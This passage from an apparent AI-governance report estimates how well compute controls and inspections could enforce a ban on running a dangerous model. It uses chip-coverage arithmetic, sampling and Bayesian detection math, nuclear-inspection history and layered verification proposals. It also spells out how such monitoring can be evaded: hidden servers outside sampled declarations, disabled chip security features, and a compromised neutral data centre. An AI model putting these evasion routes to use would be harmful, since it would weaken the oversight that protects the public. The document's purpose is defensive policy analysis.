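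Gaming cards are less of a problem with larger models, but they still matter. Nineteen of Nvidia's RTX 5090s have 608 GB of memory between them, just enough for a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits. At their 2025 price they would cost less than $50,000, far less than eight H100s. Connecting 19 cards would be awkward and the model would run more slowly, so most businesses would still prefer a proper server, but a group with no legal way to get one might accept those drawbacks.

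Leaving out consumer GPUs is therefore reasonable for a limit on training but a serious omission for a ban on inference, especially if the model is small.

### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose the world has *N* chips that could run a banned model, the authority covers a share *c* of them, and each copy of the model needs *k* chips. The uncovered chips could then run at most

copies = *N* × (1 − *c*) / *k*

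With 20 million chips, 99 per cent coverage and eight chips per copy, 200,000 chips are uncovered and could run 25,000 copies.

To rule out even one copy, the authority would have to leave fewer than eight chips uncovered. Eight is 0.00004 per cent of 20 million, so coverage would have to exceed 99.99996 per cent. The table shows how the result changes with coverage and with the number of chips each copy needs. The first row corresponds to Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million missing chips.

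| Coverage | Uncovered chips | Copies at 8 chips each | Copies at 64 chips each | Copies at 10,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 15,625 | 100 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 25,000 | 3,125 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 2,500 | 312 | 2 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 250 | 31 | 0 |
| 99.9999% | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If a model needed 10,000 chips, coverage of just over 99.95 per cent would leave too few uncovered chips to run it. That would be very hard, but it is imaginable with good factory records and thorough inspections. For a model that needs eight chips, the authority would have to account for all but seven of the world's chips. An inventory of millions of chips is unlikely to be that accurate, even if everyone is honest.

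The formula makes several simplifications, and most of them exaggerate the number of hidden copies:

- It assumes that all uncovered chips work and are in groups large enough to run the model. If 200,000 uncovered chips belonged to 50,000 owners with four each, none of them could run an eight-chip model without cooperating.
- It assumes that every owner of an uncovered chip wants to run the banned model. Many would be universities or small companies that had never heard of it.
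- It counts all chips sold, although several million were not yet running at the end of 2025.

Other simplifications make the formula too optimistic. It assumes the controls work perfectly, so that no covered chip ever runs the model, and it leaves out gaming cards and chips from smaller designers. The formula also assumes each H100-equivalent has the memory of one H100, which could make it too optimistic or too pessimistic. A B200, for example, has 180 GB, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, so four could hold the trillion-parameter model that needs eight H100s.

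The percentage covered can also rise while the danger stays the same. Suppose 200,000 of 20 million chips are hidden, and the stock then grows to 50 million with every new chip covered. Coverage rises from 99 to 99.6 per cent, but the hidden chips can still run 25,000 copies. An authority should therefore report how many chips it thinks are missing, as well as the share it covers.

### What 99 per cent coverage would still achieve

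Without any controls, 20 million chips could run 2.5 million copies of an eight-chip model. If controls covered 99 per cent of the chips, the remaining 200,000 could run 25,000 copies. Someone who wanted to use the model across the whole economy, or give it to every soldier and official in a large country, would have a hundredth of the hardware otherwise available.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If one state somehow held all 200,000 uncovered chips, it would have about half the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2024 and about a ninth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

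In 2025 OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power to serve about a billion people. At the same rate, 200,000 H100-equivalents could serve around 230 million. A secret project couldn't offer its model to the public without revealing itself, so it would more likely use the chips for research, and 200,000 are enough for that to be dangerous. The earlier example of 10,000 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, each with long working notes, needed about 6,600 chips. The 200,000 uncovered chips could support 30 such projects, and the authority would need about 99.97 per cent coverage to rule out even one.

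Detection can add to coverage by forcing a state to spread its hidden chips across many sites. If inspectors could find every site with 10,000 or more H100s, a state with 200,000 hidden chips would have to divide them among more than 20 sites. If inspectors could find sites with 1,000, it would need more than 200. Each site needs electricity, cooling and people who know what it is for, and any of those people might talk. A state would have to keep all of these sites secret to run 25,000 copies of a model, but it could run one copy on a single server in one room.

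## Arms-control experience and the mathematics of detection

Inspectors who can't find every chip may still catch many violations, and the fear of detection may prevent others. States have relied on incomplete checks in nuclear arms control for over half a century. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, lists three purposes of verification: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let states that follow the rules prove it. Incomplete checks can help with all three, but they help much more against large violations than small ones.

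### Checking a random sample

Suppose a data centre logs every job its chips run, and an inspector can check any of those jobs by recomputation. Checking them all would take about as much computing power as the data centre itself has, so the inspector picks some at random. If a share *f* of the jobs break the rules and the inspector checks *n* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

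Each check has a 1 − *f* chance of landing on a permitted job, so the chance that all *n* checks do is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one lands on a prohibited job is therefore 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If one job in 1,000 breaks the rules and an inspector checks 3,000 at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is about 95 per cent. That chance is almost the same whether there are a million jobs or a billion, but catching rarer violations takes many more checks.

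| Share of jobs that break the rules | Checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The formula assumes that the inspector recognises every violation in the sample. If the inspector recognises only half of them, *f* is effectively halved, and 3,000 checks have a 78 per cent chance of detecting a violation instead of 95 per cent.

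Even a small daily chance of detection adds up if the violation continues. Suppose an operator runs a million jobs a day, one of which uses a banned model, and an inspector checks 3,000 of them at random. The chance of detection is 0.3 per cent each day and 2 per cent over a week, but it reaches 67 per cent over a year. A state would therefore be taking a serious risk if it needed the banned model for a year of research, but not if it needed it for only a week.

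The operator can avoid this risk by running the banned model on a server the inspector doesn't know about. None of the logged jobs then break the rules, so *f* is zero, and the formula gives a zero chance of detection however many jobs the inspector checks.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a system in which inspectors would choose serial numbers at random from a country's declarations and ask to see those chips. If 1 per cent of 20 million declared chips had gone missing, 299 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only eight were missing, inspectors would have to check more than six million chips for the same chance. Undeclared chips would never be sampled, because inspectors would choose only from the declarations.

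### What inspectors learn from finding nothing

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is cheating. It sends inspectors whose search would catch 60 per cent of cheats and never raises a false alarm. If they find nothing, the government should still think there is about a 9 per cent chance that the rival is cheating.

If 20 out of 100 rivals like this one were cheating, the inspectors would catch 12 of them and miss eight. They would also find nothing in the 80 honest countries. They would therefore find nothing in 88 countries, and the chance that any one of these is cheating would be 8/88, or about 9 per cent. A search that catches 95 per cent of cheats would miss one, which lowers the chance to 1/81, or about 1 per cent.

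This is an example of Bayes' rule, which gives the general result

chance of cheating after a clean search = *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance of cheating before the search and *d* is the share of cheats that the search would catch. A more suspicious government needs a better search to reach the same confidence. If it started with a 50 per cent chance of cheating, the 95 per cent search would lower this to about 5 per cent.

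Real searches raise false alarms. If the 60 per cent search also flagged 5 per cent of honest countries, it would flag 12 cheats and four honest countries, so a quarter of the accusations would be false.

The value of *d* also depends on what a cheat is hiding. Suppose a search would find 95 per cent of hidden sites with 10,000 chips but only 1 per cent of hidden sites with a single server. If inspectors find nothing, a government that initially put the chance of each kind of site at 20 per cent can lower its estimate to about 1 per cent for the large site, but only to 19.8 per cent for the server. The search would therefore give strong reassurance about a large training run, but almost no evidence that nobody was running one copy of a banned model.

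### When the risk of detection deters cheating

Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for someone who cheats only if they expect to get away with it. A covert adversary will follow the rules if

*d* × *C* > *G*

where *d* is the chance of detection, *C* is the cost of detection to the cheat, and *G* is what the cheat would gain. If a state would gain $1 billion from cheating and lose $5 billion in trade if others found out, any chance of detection above 20 per cent should deter it.

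The longer a secret project runs, the more likely inspectors are to discover it, because they need to succeed only once. A project with a 5 per cent chance of discovery each month has a 71 per cent chance of discovery over two years. The cheat can practise evading detection in private on copies of the monitoring equipment, but that doesn't help much against an employee revealing the project.

States tolerate weaker checks when they think secret cheating would do little harm. Harack and colleagues point out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. States took decades to agree on the Chemical Weapons Convention because they wanted to solve verification first.

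Deterrence is much less reliable if a few hidden copies of a model are very valuable. Suppose a state expects a banned model to give it a military advantage worth $100 billion. A $5 billion penalty would not deter it even if detection were certain. A $200 billion penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 50 per cent, which is hard to imagine for a single server in an ordinary building.

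The harm from cheating may also be irreversible. Inspectors who find a secret reactor before it has produced enough plutonium for a bomb can still prevent the bomb. But if a banned model has already designed a weapon or a more capable AI system, seizing the server won't undo that, and the cheat might be harder to punish because it is now more powerful. Inspectors therefore need to detect such cheating before the damage is done, but a 5 per cent chance of detection per month gives them only about a 1 per cent chance of catching a project that takes a week.

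Finally, the cheat has to believe that others will impose the penalty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list possible responses, including sanctions, export controls and even military attacks, and note that these would harm both sides. A government accused of cheating could also blame a company or a faulty sensor. Harack and colleagues note that cyberattacks are far more common than wars, partly because victims often can't tell who attacked them. A treaty could help by setting out how states would investigate a suspicious result, from a request for an explanation to a temporary shutdown of the data centre. But a terrorist group with one server may not care about any penalty a treaty could impose.

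### The record of nuclear inspections

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, nearly all countries without nuclear weapons have promised never to make them. They declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check it.

IAEA inspectors make quick, rough measurements of many containers, which would reveal that someone had taken a lot of material from a few of them. They also make precise measurements of a random sample, in case someone has taken a little from many. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. It tries to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms for plutonium. Critics think a bomb could be made with much less.

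Baker found no case in which a state had tried to divert that much material from a facility under the treaty's standard inspections. States that wanted a bomb built secret facilities instead, as Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria did while the IAEA was inspecting their declared sites. The inspections missed the secret facilities. Part of Iraq's programme was in buildings next to ones that inspectors visited. Iraq nearly made a bomb, which outsiders discovered only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

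The negotiators had designed the inspections mainly for declared sites. Baker reports several explanations from experts:

- Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret facilities and report them.
- They thought that most countries would find it too difficult to produce nuclear fuel entirely by themselves.
- They believed that governments would not let inspectors search widely.
- The IAEA had no good methods for finding undeclared sites.

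After Iraq, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors take environmental samples almost anywhere in a country that accepts it. As of 2023, Baker knew of no major failure by this stronger system, or by the strongest systems for verifying US–Russian missile limits and nuclear test bans. A network of about 300 sensors, built for a test ban that has still not entered into force, detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

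This is a strong record, but few states are known to have tested the systems. Iran is the only one known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the Additional Protocol, and inspectors detected undeclared nuclear activities there. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 countries with the strongest agreements had undeclared material or activities. A programme that stayed secret would also be missing from the record. Baker thinks there are probably few such programmes, because states with nuclear weapons usually want others to know they have them.

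Even successful detection can take years. The United States accused Russia of breaking a treaty on intermediate-range missiles about five years after Russia began developing the missile. Baker tentatively considers this soon enough, because Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles five years after the accusation. But five years would be a very long time for someone's use of a dangerous AI model to go undetected.

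The IAEA has also depended heavily on national intelligence agencies. Baker counted four countries where it investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Iran, North Korea and Syria, it acted mainly on tips from these agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI authority would probably need similar help to find hidden chips.

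### Comparing chips with plutonium

Nuclear material is a useful comparison for AI chips because governments and companies own both, and inspectors have to count them without learning secrets. Baker concludes that, with substantial preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large AI training runs would be no worse than those states have already managed in nuclear arms control. Chips are easier in one respect, because fewer companies can make them.

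Nuclear inspectors have some advantages that chip inspectors would lack. Centrifuges that enrich uranium scatter distinctive particles, which inspectors can detect from some distance. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors also don't have to work out what a computer is calculating. Governments had seen what nuclear weapons could do before they agreed to inspections, while some of the risks from AI are still speculative.

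The comparison with nuclear arms control is weakest for a ban on running a particular model. Making plutonium or highly enriched uranium is the hardest part of building a bomb, so a secret programme needs a reactor or an enrichment plant as well as people who can design the weapon. The hardest part of making a chip happens in a factory, and tens of millions of chips already exist. A state that has hidden eight suitable chips and a copy of the model's weights needs little more than electricity. It can also copy the weights as often as it likes, which nobody can do with plutonium.

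Baker's optimism does not extend to restricting inference. The study deals with training on thousands of specialised chips, and its proposed inspections are meant to detect "many" hidden chips. Baker also assumes that consumer chips would not be a way to get around the rules.

### Two hopeful assessments

Two years later, Baker and four co-authors published a more detailed plan as a working paper for RAND, based on published research and 18 interviews with experts. To verify rules on large-scale AI, Baker and colleagues would have inspectors establish four things:

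- Owners have described the work on their declared chips accurately.
- That work follows the rules.
- Declared chips have done no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has a large hidden cluster.

A cheat will look for the easiest of these to get around, so the regime is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors caught 99 per cent of each of the first three kinds of violation but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, a well-informed cheat would hide a cluster and face a 30 per cent chance of detection.

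Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish all four things. The table lists the layers, and its last column covers a case outside the plan's scope, in which somebody uses a few hidden chips to run a model.

| Layer | What could reveal a violation | Why a few hidden chips might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' signed records of their work | The chips may be too old to have the features, or their owner may have disabled them |
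| Network taps | Data passing between chips that doesn't match the declared work | Nobody has installed a tap |
| Power meters and other sensors | Chips using more power than their declared work needs | Nobody has installed a sensor |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Very few people know |
| Interviews | Contradictions between staff members' accounts | Inspectors don't know whom to interview |
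| National intelligence | Informants, hacked files and intercepted messages | A small team leaves few traces |

Baker and colleagues expect these layers to work for activities that use thousands of chips for several months. They exclude smaller activities because checking them would need more precise methods and might intrude on people's own computers. They acknowledge that a leading model might be dangerous even when run at small scale. Security features and network taps might help with small-scale use if they kept the model's weights encrypted and confined to monitored chips, but this would not work if anyone could download the weights.

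The personnel-based layers could start fairly soon, since whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but the technical layers need much more work. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the security features that it and AMD build into their processors. Baker and colleagues also think that no regime could block violations of a fixed size forever, because chips and algorithms keep improving. They see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

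The Oxford report reaches a similar conclusion about data centres. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could do so after five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. They describe two technical routes. One uses security features that some AI chips already have, and the other adds monitoring hardware to the data centre's network. Either way, the process would go roughly as follows:

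1. The chips or the network monitors produce hashes of the data and programs that the data centre uses, and the other side receives the hashes.
2. The data centre's owner later enters the original data into a neutral data centre, which both sides have built and guard together.
3. The hashes confirm that the owner has entered the right data.
4. The neutral data centre runs the other side's secret tests on it and releases only the results.

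Harack and colleagues deliberately make some pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms may improve rapidly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty has to cover.

They are much less hopeful about mobile devices in sensitive fields, especially weapons. They rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and still "limited" after five years of serious effort. Some of the difficulties are technical, but the political ones are severe. To prove that a drone follows the rules, an army might have to reveal information that would help an enemy defeat it. Drones also move around, unlike data centres, so inspectors can't monitor them at a fixed site.

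Aaron Scher, who doubted in 2024 that broad restrictions on chips could give strong guarantees, is one of the Oxford report's authors. Its authors don't all endorse every claim in it, but the two positions are compatible. Scher and Thiergart's doubts were mainly about covering every chip, while Harack and colleagues mostly consider how to verify what happens in data centres that both sides have inspected. Harack and colleagues rely largely on satellites and intelligence agencies to find undeclared sites. They also warn that the best consumer GPUs are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might have to cover consumer GPUs too or limit what they can do.

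### When layers share a blind spot

Several imperfect layers of detection can be very effective together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two searches would each catch 60 per cent of violations, and the second is just as likely to catch those that the first missed. Together they would catch 84 per cent. If both found nothing, an estimated 20 per cent chance of a violation would fall to about 4 per cent. Six independent layers that each caught only half of all violations would together catch 98 per cent.

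If the second search misses exactly the same cheats as the first, the suspicion stays at 9 per cent. This happens when a single circumstance defeats both searches. For example, network taps and power meters measure very different things, but inspectors cannot attach either one to a chip they have not located.

A chip locked to run only approved work is a partial exception, because the lock should keep working even after someone hides the chip. Baker and colleagues suggest such locks as a safeguard against hidden clusters. But somebody first has to find the chip factories and make sure they build in the lock, and may also have to track down older chips that lack it. That search would probably depend on satellite images, informants and intelligence, so Baker and colleagues consider the lock only partly independent of the other layers.

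The Oxford report's two routes also share weaknesses. Both need inspectors to confirm that a data centre contains only the agreed equipment, and both send data to the neutral data centre for testing. If one side secretly gained control of the neutral data centre, it could falsify the results of both routes.

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. OpenAI's credits for GPT-4 list 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If each of them independently had a 1 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the sampling formula gives a 94 per cent chance that at least one would. Running a finished model on a single server might take five people, which would lower the chance to 5 per cent. It could be even lower if the state chose five loyal people and watched them closely.
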